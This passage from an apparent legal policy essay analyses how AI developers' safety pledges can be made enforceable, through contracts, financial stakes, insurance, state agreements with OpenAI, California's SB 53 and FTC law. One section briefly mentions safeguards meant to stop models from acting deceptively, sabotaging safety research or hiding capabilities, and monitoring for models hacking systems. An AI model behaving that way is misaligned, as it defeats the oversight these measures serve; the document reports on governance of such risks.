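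Customers are the easiest counterparties to find, because the developer already sells to them. However, a customer may want the new model more than the safeguards, and a large one can use its bargaining power to loosen restrictions. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War is an example, although in that case the customer accepted the limits and OpenAI could enforce them. According to Lawfare, Pentagon leaders insisted on "any lawful use" as a baseline. The contract restricts controversial uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by referring to legal authorities that the government controls.

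OpenAI says the contract ties the department to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that a court would read "lawful purposes" to mean lawful at the time of use, so a later change in the law could permit more uses. Draft (c) would have a similar weakness if it defined safeguards S by a standard that the developer could rewrite, so it should cite a dated version of that standard.

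### Why the public usually cannot sue

The people threatened by a dangerous model would not be parties to any of these contracts. To sue as intended beneficiaries under section 302 of the Restatement, they would have to show that recognising their right would carry out the parties' intention. They would also have to show either that the performance would pay a debt the promisee owes them or that the promisee intends the performance to benefit them.

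In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. The company failed to provide enough pressure during a fire, which destroyed a warehouse. The warehouse's owner sued under the city's contract and lost. Judge Cardozo thought it improbable that the company had meant to be liable to every member of the public for such losses, given how crushing the burden could be. A court would probably reason the same way about a developer that sold a subscription to a hospital group and then faced claims from a whole city's residents.

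California's test is also demanding. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's supreme court held that an employee could not sue her employer's payroll company for miscalculating her wages. An outsider can sue only if benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, not just an effect the parties knew about, and if a right to sue fits the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations. The developer and the hospital group would say their purpose was to buy and sell software. Many commercial contracts also state that only the parties have rights under them.

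The contract can avoid this problem by naming the patients' association as a beneficiary, so that the association can act for the patients much as one trustee acts for thousands of bondholders. The association would still need money for lawyers and a remedy worth pursuing.

### What a court would normally award

Suppose the developer launches in July without V's certificate, and the hospital group proves it. The ordinary remedy is enough money to put the group in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. If the hospitals' insurers make them disconnect the system, the group might recover the $2 million it spent on installation. If nothing goes wrong, the group may have no loss to recover and receive only a token amount.

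A non-profit would usually have a weaker claim to damages, because an early launch costs it no money. Harm to the public doesn't increase the award, since damages compensate only the party that holds the contract. A developer that gained $500 million from launching and paid $2 million in damages would still be $498 million ahead.

A court can instead order a party to perform. American judges normally do this only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they dislike orders that require long supervision. Draft (c) suits a court order because it forbids a single act. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English court would not make an opera singer perform at a theatre, but it did forbid her to sing for anyone else while her contract lasted. Similarly, a judge could more easily order a developer to wait for a certificate than supervise the building of safeguards. The non-profit has a good argument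 that money is inadequate, because nobody can measure its loss in money.

The hospital group would have only the two weeks before the rival's release to learn of the planned launch, file its claim and persuade a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but they normally require the applicant to provide security in case the order proves wrong. If a delay could cost the developer $500 million, a non-profit might be unable to provide enough. The contract should therefore waive the security requirement where the law permits and state that an early launch would cause irreparable harm, though a judge might not treat that statement as conclusive. An order issued after the launch could still make the developer withdraw its model from sale, but the developer could not recall model weights it had already published.

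A court can also take away what a party gained by breaking a contract. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution allows this for a deliberate breach when damages would not adequately protect the other party's rights. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had taken more river water than an interstate agreement allowed. The US Supreme Court made it pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million from its own gain. An advantage of using this remedy against a developer is that the amount would grow with the value of the launch. But courts rarely grant it, and the hospital group would have to show how much of the developer's profit came from launching early. The remedy is a weak deterrent because a developer could not be confident in June that it would lose its gain.

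### Fixing the sum in advance

The parties can avoid arguments about loss by agreeing in the contract what the developer will pay for a breach. Section 356 of the Restatement allows this if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and a court will not enforce it. If the hospital group might lose between $2 million and $20 million, a clause setting damages at $10 million would have a good chance of being enforced, but one setting them at $1 billion would not.

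A safety commitment can deter an early launch only if the sum reflects what the developer would gain, but under this rule the sum is enforceable only if it reflects what the counterparty would lose. Putting the money in a bond does not help, because under section 356 a penalty in a bond is also unenforceable beyond the actual loss.

English law gives the parties more freedom to set the consequences of a breach. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld terms under which the seller of an advertising business lost tens of millions of dollars of the price for competing with the buyer. The court asked whether the consequence of a breach was "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in performance. In the same judgment, it upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis for overstaying the two-hour limit in a free car park. The company that ran the car park had suffered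 no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers. A safety non-profit could similarly argue that it has a legitimate interest in safeguards even if an early launch causes it no direct loss.

A billion-dollar sum might still be out of proportion to that interest. The developer and a British non-profit could choose English law for their contract, but a California court might refuse to apply it if the result conflicted with the state's policy on penalties.

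Spreading the promise among many customers may work better. If 500 hospital groups each agreed damages of $2 million, and each could reasonably expect to lose about that much, the developer would owe $1 billion for breaking the promise, without a penalty in any contract. It would also have to persuade all 500 to waive the promise. But every customer needs a plausible loss, and one whose service continued normally after the launch would have trouble justifying even $2 million.

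A contract can also adjust the price instead of penalizing a breach. The hospital group might pay a higher fee for each month in which the developer has complied with draft (c), so the developer would lose future income by launching early. Courts look at the substance of such terms as well as their wording, but a genuine price adjustment is much more likely to be enforced than a fine. The amount at stake is also limited to what a customer would willingly pay.

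### How large the stake has to be

A stake is something valuable that the developer loses if it breaks the promise. In the earlier formula, a stake *L* deters a breach worth *G* only if *p* × *L* is at least *G*, where *p* is the chance that the developer actually loses the stake.

All the figures in this example are invented. Launching early is worth $500 million. The breach comes to light with probability 0.8, and someone then enforces the contract successfully with probability 0.625. So

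*p* = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5

*L* ≥ $500 million / 0.5 = $1 billion.

Better drafting can reduce the amount needed. If a neutral agent held the money and had to pay it out whenever a launch came before V's certificate, *p* might rise to 0.95, and a stake of about $526 million would be enough. The risk to the developer's reputation is also a deterrent, so the stake does not have to be large enough to deter a breach by itself.

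For the largest developers, *G* could be far greater. A launch that raised the value of a $2 trillion developer by 1 per cent would be worth $20 billion to its shareholders. At *p* = 0.5, the stake would have to be $40 billion. Few companies could set aside that much cash, and a board would have trouble justifying it. Shares would be more practical. A developer could agree to issue 2 per cent of its stock to a charity if it launched without a certificate, which would cost existing shareholders about $40 billion at that valuation and require no cash. The stake would also grow if the launch made the company more valuable. A smaller stake would still deter breaches that are worth less.

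Insolvency weakens any stake that the developer has only promised to pay. A company with $300 million left can lose no more than that, whatever the contract says. If it expects to fail unless it launches first, it may have nothing to lose by breaking its promise, so the promise is weakest when the company has the strongest reason to break it. A stake made up of the company's own shares would be no better if the company became insolvent.

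The usual way to secure a promised payment is to put the money out of the developer's reach beforehand. In an escrow, a neutral agent holds the money and releases it under fixed instructions. With a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay when it receives specified documents and then recovers the money from the developer, so the bank bears the risk that the developer can't repay it. Either arrangement costs the developer money even if it keeps its word. If $1 billion in escrow earned 4 per cent and the developer could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the pledge would cost it $60 million a year. The developer might also be able to sue to get most of the stake back if it legally counted as a penalty.

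### Who should receive the money

The economist Oliver Williamson studied stakes of this kind in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He considered a supplier that must build a specialised plant to serve one buyer. If the buyer cancels, the plant is worth little to anyone else, so the supplier may refuse to build it or charge more to cover the risk. The buyer can solve this by putting up something it would lose on cancelling, which Williamson called a hostage, and may get a better price in return. A developer might post a stake for the same reason, if hospitals would then pay more or commit for longer.

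Williamson saw that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so the best hostage is one that the giver values highly but the holder does not. In his illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the one the other side would less like to keep.

If the hospital group stood to receive $1 billion for a breach, it might invent one, or refuse to let V approve a better safeguard in the hope that the developer would commit one. Sending the money to an unconnected charity would remove that temptation but leave the group with little reason to pay for a lawsuit. An agent that pays the charity automatically would solve both problems if the trigger is simple enough to apply without a trial.

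Neither arrangement stops the group from selling a waiver. If the stake works, the developer never forfeits it, so the group does not expect to collect it. If the developer offers $5 million for permission to launch early, the group gains $5 million and gives up nothing it expected to receive. The larger the stake, the more the developer would pay for that permission. V or the patients' association therefore needs a say in any waiver, as it does in any amendment.

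### Enel's missed emissions target

Companies have already tied large amounts of money to promises about their future conduct. A sustainability-linked bond is a loan from investors on which the borrower pays more interest if it misses a stated target. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first one in 2019. Its bonds specify a measure, a target and a date, and an outside firm checks Enel's figures. KPMG checked those for 2022, according to Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report*.

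Enel had promised to cut the emissions from its power stations to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Enel's *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) gave the result as 160 grams, 30 per cent lower than the year before. Enel blamed the missed target on the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Italy had required its coal plants to run as much as possible until September 2023, and Spain had delayed closing another. Without these measures, the company said, it would have beaten the target comfortably.

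The interest rate rose anyway, by a quarter of a percentage point, on five bonds worth €5.75 billion and on dollar bonds worth $4.75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* observed that Enel did not try to avoid paying. Investors did not have to prove that the miss had harmed them or that it was Enel's fault. Enel had not promised to meet the target, only to pay more if it missed, so missing it was not a breach of contract and the higher rate looks more like a price than a penalty.

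Enel also could not unilaterally lower the target in its existing bonds, whereas a developer can lower the commitments in its own safety framework. Enel could only choose easier targets for new bonds. *Takeaways from Enel's sustainability-linked bonds performance targets* (Leung, 2024) noted that Enel's January 2024 plan reduced the 2025 target for renewables from 76 to 73 per cent of its generating capacity.

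Missing the target cost Enel little, about €25 million a year in extra interest. Bloomberg reported an estimate of €83 million over the life of the bonds, while GlobalCapital put the maximum at about €96 million. S&P Global (2023) reported that Enel itself had calculated about €80 million before the result was known. Leung, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, considered the annual cost a very limited incentive because it equalled about 1 per cent of Enel's interest expense and 0.1 per cent of its operating earnings before depreciation. Enel had also linked a €13.5 billion credit facility to the target, but the increase there was only five basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

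Academic research on other issuers raises similar doubts. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared early sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary ones and found that issuers tended to save more from a lower initial interest rate than they stood to pay for missing their targets. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) showed how an issuer can shrink the penalty by setting a late target date or keeping the right to repay early. The initial saving may since have disappeared for most issuers. GlobalCapital reported in 2024 that most bankers saw little chance of getting a lower rate, though Enel's head of finance insisted that his company still did.

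Investors had no reason to regret Enel's missed emissions target. After Enel confirmed the miss, the affected bonds outperformed its other bonds by 0.59 per cent on average, IPE reported. Gaining from a miss is harmless when investors cannot influence a power company's emissions, but it would matter more if an AI developer's lenders had to decide whether to waive a safety condition.

The usual terms would be far too weak for AI. If a developer had $10 billion of debt and accepted a 25-basis-point increase in its interest rate for launching without V's certificate, an early launch would cost it $25 million a year. To put $1 billion at stake over five years, the increase would have to be two percentage points, eight times the usual figure. The contract would also have to cover launches by other companies, because a developer might license its model to one of them and let that company launch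 it. Similarly, selling its Russian power stations in 2022 helped Enel lower its emissions figure, even though the plants could keep burning fuel under a new owner.

### The Windfall Clause

No frontier developer is publicly known to have posted money or shares that it would forfeit for breaking a safety promise. The best-developed proposal for a binding financial commitment by AI companies, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), would instead have them sign a contract now to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits they later earn from AI.

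The obligation depends on a company's profits as a share of the whole world's annual output. In the paper's illustration, a company would owe:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output
- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent
- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent
- 50 per cent of anything above that.

If a company earned $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion.

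Like the sample pledge, the proposal relies on timing. A company that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of such profits decades from now gives up little by signing today. O'Keefe and colleagues use this to answer the objection that directors may not give away so much of their shareholders' money. American courts judge a corporate decision by what directors knew when they made it. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth little. The options later brought him more than $5 billion, but that did not make the grant improper.

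The danger is that a company will look for a way out once the clause takes effect. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique by the AI safety researcher, argues that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape. That figure seems to assume a clause that takes nearly everything. Under the illustrative rates, and with world output at $100 trillion, the company would owe about $2.3 trillion. Leike's point still holds, because avoiding a payment of that size would justify very large legal fees.

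O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might exploit loopholes or simply refuse to pay. They propose careful drafting, monitoring, and small payments before profits reach the windfall level, which would test the arrangement while little money is involved. They concede that the clause alone probably can't solve deliberate defiance. This matters because a company with profits on that scale might be more powerful than the body trying to collect. The sample pledge has an advantage here because the developer can put its stake in escrow before the launch, which is impossible with future profits.

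A promise to donate also needs a counterparty with an enforceable right. Courts have sometimes enforced charitable pledges without an ordinary bargain, but a contract in which the recipient gives something in return would be safer. OpenAI formerly capped what its investors could earn, with the excess going to its nonprofit, but replaced the cap with ordinary shares in its 2025 restructuring.

Other critics would prefer governments to tax windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better overall, but reply that the clause needs only the consent of individual companies and could distribute money across borders. It could also reduce a company's obligation if taxes rose. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers, giving them more power and possibly making them race harder. This objection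 is weaker if an independent body distributes the money, because managers would then have much less to gain than if a foundation they controlled did so.

The clause might also make companies more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to a model in which firms race to develop powerful AI and can cut back on safety to go faster. Some versions of the clause produce full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff, but only if the firms sign before any of them has a clear lead. Safety improves because a smaller prize gives each firm less reason to take risks to win it. In theory, the higher expected payoff also addresses the worry that no firm would want to join.

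### Insurance that depends on safeguards

Insurance puts a smaller amount at stake, but companies already sell it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and it assesses a system before insuring it. The American start-up AIUC, which launched the same year, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. In 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC's certification. These products mainly cover commercial failures, such as an agent giving a customer false information, not the launch of a frontier model above level X.

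An insurer can make safeguards a condition of cover, charge more without them, or cancel a policy if the customer lied about them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer has more reason than most counterparties to check such claims, because it may have to pay if they are false.

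An insurer has no financial reason to demand protection against losses above its policy limit. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer loses no more in a $10 billion disaster than in a $50 million one. A developer that expects to gain $500 million from an early launch might also choose to go uninsured for three months.

The hospital group could make that choice more expensive by requiring the developer to hold insurance that lapses if it launches without V's certificate, and by reserving the right to stop paying for the group's subscription if the insurance ends. If most of the developer's customers insisted on the same terms, launching without the certificate would also put its revenue at risk.

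## Public authorities and laws that hold developers to their own words

A customer or an insurer may stop caring about a safety promise once waiving it is more profitable. A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, has less to gain from an early launch. He can demand documents before he sues, and he often doesn't have to show that a breach cost the state any money. To hold developers to promises they drafted themselves, governments have negotiated undertakings with them, passed laws that require them to follow their published policies, and sued over false statements about their practices.

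### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so either state could have challenged the plan in court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorney general can therefore act for the residents of a threatened city, who could rarely sue on a private contract themselves.

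On 27 October 2025, California and OpenAI signed a memorandum setting out the state's terms. The state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for the company's commitments, so the memorandum resembles a bargain much more than a safety framework does. Its main safety terms keep stockholders' interests out of directors' safety decisions and let the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release. Delaware announced nearly identical conditions the next day.

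Neither state obtained a pledge like the sample one. The terms specify who decides about a dangerous model and which reasons they may consider, but leave the decision to them. The memorandum is vague where it mentions results. It says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a commitment that almost any measure could satisfy.

The memorandum is more precise about changes. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

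- a change of control of OpenAI Group, the operating company
- a change to the mission in that company's charter
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the other rights attached to its special shares
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

The notice period does not begin if the notice leaves out material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts to study the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives him no right to refuse the change. If he thought it unlawful, he would have three weeks to negotiate or to ask a court to stop it under his general powers over charities. The Foundation must also give him advance notice of a change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance. Delaware's announcement likewise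 mentions advance notice of significant governance changes without giving a period.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it had promised. That remedy works well for a term such as the one keeping the committee's chair off the company's board, because a judge can easily tell whether OpenAI has complied. It is less useful once a launch has already happened. The California Attorney General also decided not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and he reserved all his rights. In principle he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him, but undoing a restructuring after investors have put in billions would be drastic, so this threat was strongest before the deal closed.

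OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone, because termination requires both parties' written consent. This makes the memorandum much firmer than a framework that OpenAI's own managers can rewrite. However, some of its terms last only while the Foundation keeps its special shares. If the Foundation gave up those shares, that would probably count as a change of control and require the 21 days' notice.

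California relies largely on meetings to find out whether OpenAI is complying. Senior members of the company must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Under these terms, the office learns what OpenAI chooses to raise, whereas an embedded evaluator can look for things the company has missed.

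The campaigners who had fought OpenAI's earlier plans had mixed views of the result. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation's powers are not illusory in the contract-law sense, since the company would break its charter by ignoring them. Weissman's complaint is that the people who hold these powers may not want to use them. The memorandum does little about that beyond requiring training for directors who sit on both boards and keeping a few Foundation directors off the company's board.

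An attorney general also has reasons to go easy on a large local employer. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs OpenAI creates in California, and its first numbered term commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state might waive a commitment to keep such benefits, much as a customer might waive a pledge for a discount. Still, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who signed the memorandum, sued OpenAI less than thirteen months later.

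### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary.

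It describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

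A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, compared the Accord with the agreements CFIUS negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The official's article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, notes that the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach of them. The companies use the firmer "will" only when they commit to meeting regularly and working on standards.

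That reading is slightly too severe. Near the end of the text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An ordinary reader could fairly take that as a promise, but it is a poor basis for a lawsuit. The government gave nothing in return, the text does not identify anyone who may enforce it, and terms such as "robust internal controls" have no agreed meaning, as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky observed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety for themselves and would face no consequences for a breach.

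The two attorneys general got firmer terms than the White House did largely because OpenAI needed something from them. CFIUS has similar leverage because investors want its clearance. The six companies were not waiting for any federal approval when they signed the Accord, so they could offer as much or as little as they liked. A government that wants binding commitments will do best to negotiate them when a developer needs a permit, a merger clearance or a large public contract.

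### California's duty to comply

A statute can bind a developer even if the developer needs nothing from the state. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

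The law specifies which topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides what to say about each. For example, the developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It does not have to choose any particular threshold or promise to hold back a model that crosses one.

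If the developer includes the sample pledge, the pledge has legal force that it would not have on an ordinary web page. Nobody has to show that they gave something in exchange for it or relied on it. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer can still change its framework, but it must explain material changes. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's consent, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so saying that a rival is about to launch would seem to be enough.

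Suppose again that the developer has a model above level X in June and that safeguards S are three months away. Its position under Senate Bill 53 depends on the order in which it acts:

| What the developer does | Likely position under Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|
| Launches while the pledge is still in its framework | Violates the duty to comply |
| Launches, then deletes the pledge the next day | Still violates the duty, because the pledge was in force at the launch |
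| Deletes the pledge on Monday, publishes the change with its reasons, and launches on Tuesday | Probably lawful |
| Deletes the pledge on Monday, launches on Tuesday, and publishes the change in August | Violates the 30-day rule |
| Launches early and announces that it followed its framework | Violates the duty to comply and probably the rule on false statements |

A harder case lies between the third and fourth rows. The developer might adopt the amendment at a private meeting on Monday, launch on Tuesday, and publish the new text four weeks later, within the 30 days. Until then, the public would be reading a pledge the company had already dropped. A court might hold that a developer must comply with its published framework until it publishes another, or that leaving the old text online was misleading. The developer could respond that the rule gives it 30 days to publish a change. Lawmakers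 could remove the doubt by specifying that no change takes effect before it is published.

Advance publication would still give the public very little time to react. A legislature could go further by adding the conditions that the hospital group might write into draft (c), such as 90 days' notice or a rule that no amendment applies to a model already above the old threshold. Senate Bill 53 has neither condition, so a developer can still withdraw its promise openly, though the law prevents it from breaking the promise secretly and without consequences.

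The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the sanction for noncompliance as a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can sue for. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. If an early launch is worth $500 million, a single penalty is no deterrent. Even if a court counted each day of a three-month breach as a separate violation, the total would be at most about $90 million. A large company may worry more about a public finding that it broke its word, or about the evidence that would come out in court. The law also protects whistleblowers, which makes breaches more likely to come to light.

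### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of Senate Bill 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it was treating as high-risk in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without those safeguards. The allegation was unproven when Fortune reported it.

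OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In a safety report released with the model, the company had said it needed the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act independently over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability to act independently.

The disagreement exposes a gap in the duty to comply. A developer that can interpret its framework when it launches a model has some of the freedom that an amendment would give it, without having to call the new reading a material change or justify it. OpenAI may have been describing what it had meant all along, but an outsider could not easily tell, because OpenAI first gave the explanation when it released the model that depended on it.

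Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. Senate Bill 53 does not adopt that rule for developers' frameworks, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a commitment that reasonable people interpret differently. Ambiguity could therefore lower a developer's risk of a penalty. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to submit their interpretations before a launch, or by making the stricter reasonable reading binding.

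### Audits, and duties that survive an amendment

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach in most respects, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally passed a stronger rule that forbade a company to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Hochul negotiated dropped it. A developer could not have escaped that duty by editing its policy, because the duty came from the law itself.

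Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for independent audits, which could uncover breaches that an attorney general had no reason to suspect and so could not investigate. Their value, like that of an evaluator's report, would depend above all on who chooses and pays the auditor. The polluting plants in Gujarat also had to have outside audits, and for years those audits were mostly worthless.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed the oversight of AI auditors and certifiers. Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also collect reports of misconduct by auditors. The register could expose auditors who repeatedly clear bad systems, but clients could still pick a lenient auditor from it. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers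 a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. Losing that defence could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But the bill would have taken legal protection away from people injured by a model and relied instead on oversight by bodies that might compete for developers' business.

In the European Union, the starting point is a legal duty rather than a developer's own promise. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they are doing so by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

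Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it, and put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That last condition resembles draft (b), except that a regulator reviews the developer's judgment. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of adopting it.

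A developer could therefore delete the sample pledge in Europe just as it could in California, but the AI Office could still ask whether the company had adequately reduced the risk of the model it then launched. Leaving the Code would not free the company from the duties in the Act, which also apply to companies that never signed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the ceiling would be $1.5 billion. However, whether a risk is "acceptable" is a matter of judgment, and a regulator that disagrees with a developer's experts will have a harder case to prove than one that only has to compare a launch with a written promise.

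### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

Governments could hold companies to their public statements long before they passed laws on AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

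A regulator can most easily challenge a description of present practice, such as "We test every model with an outside verifier before launch", because it is either true or false on the day the company publishes it. The sample pledge is harder to challenge because it is about the future, and a company that changes its mind has not necessarily lied. A regulator could still argue that the company never intended to keep the pledge, or that it misdescribed its current rules by leaving the pledge on its website after dropping it. Draft (a) is the safest of the three for the developer because it warns readers that the plan may change.

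The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, involved a change to the company's privacy policy. Gateway had originally promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out this information anyway, including the ages and sex of customers' children. A few months later it rewrote the policy to allow this, and kept renting out information collected under the old terms.

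The FTC made three separate allegations, each of which has a counterpart in a developer's dealings with its safety policy:

1. Gateway deceived customers by renting out their information while the old promise was still published. A developer would do the same if it launched in breach of its current framework.
2. It acted unfairly by applying the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. This is the retroactive change that the Texas courts worried about in arbitration clauses.
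3. It deceived customers again by failing to tell them about the change, having promised that it would.

Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed not to apply material changes retroactively unless customers actively consented, and gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals. The settlement does not bind any court, but companies can learn from it how the FTC views such conduct.

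The second allegation would help the hospital group if it had uploaded patient records because the developer promised to protect them in a specified way. The group cannot take back records the developer has already used, so weakening the protection afterwards would be much like what Gateway did. A change to draft (c) before the next launch differs because it affects a future model, and a customer who dislikes it can cancel. Someone who has never bought anything from the developer is further still from the FTC's usual concern, even if that person faces the greatest danger.

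Section 5 has other limits as a way to enforce safety promises. Private citizens cannot sue under it, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, though it can once the company has broken an order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges about its privacy promises by accepting such an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. The main effect of a first case against an AI developer might therefore be to turn the developer's promise into an order that carries heavy penalties if broken.

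California's Unfair Competition Law is broader, covering unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, whatever the company intended. The attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue only if they have lost money or property.

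The law can apply to what a company tells the public about its own conduct, not just to its advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. The constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than political argument. A developer's account of how it tests its models looks similar to Nike's statements. The dissenting judges thought Nike was taking part in a public debate, and a developer could say the same about an essay on the future of AI, though less plausibly about a safety report.

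### California's case against OpenAI

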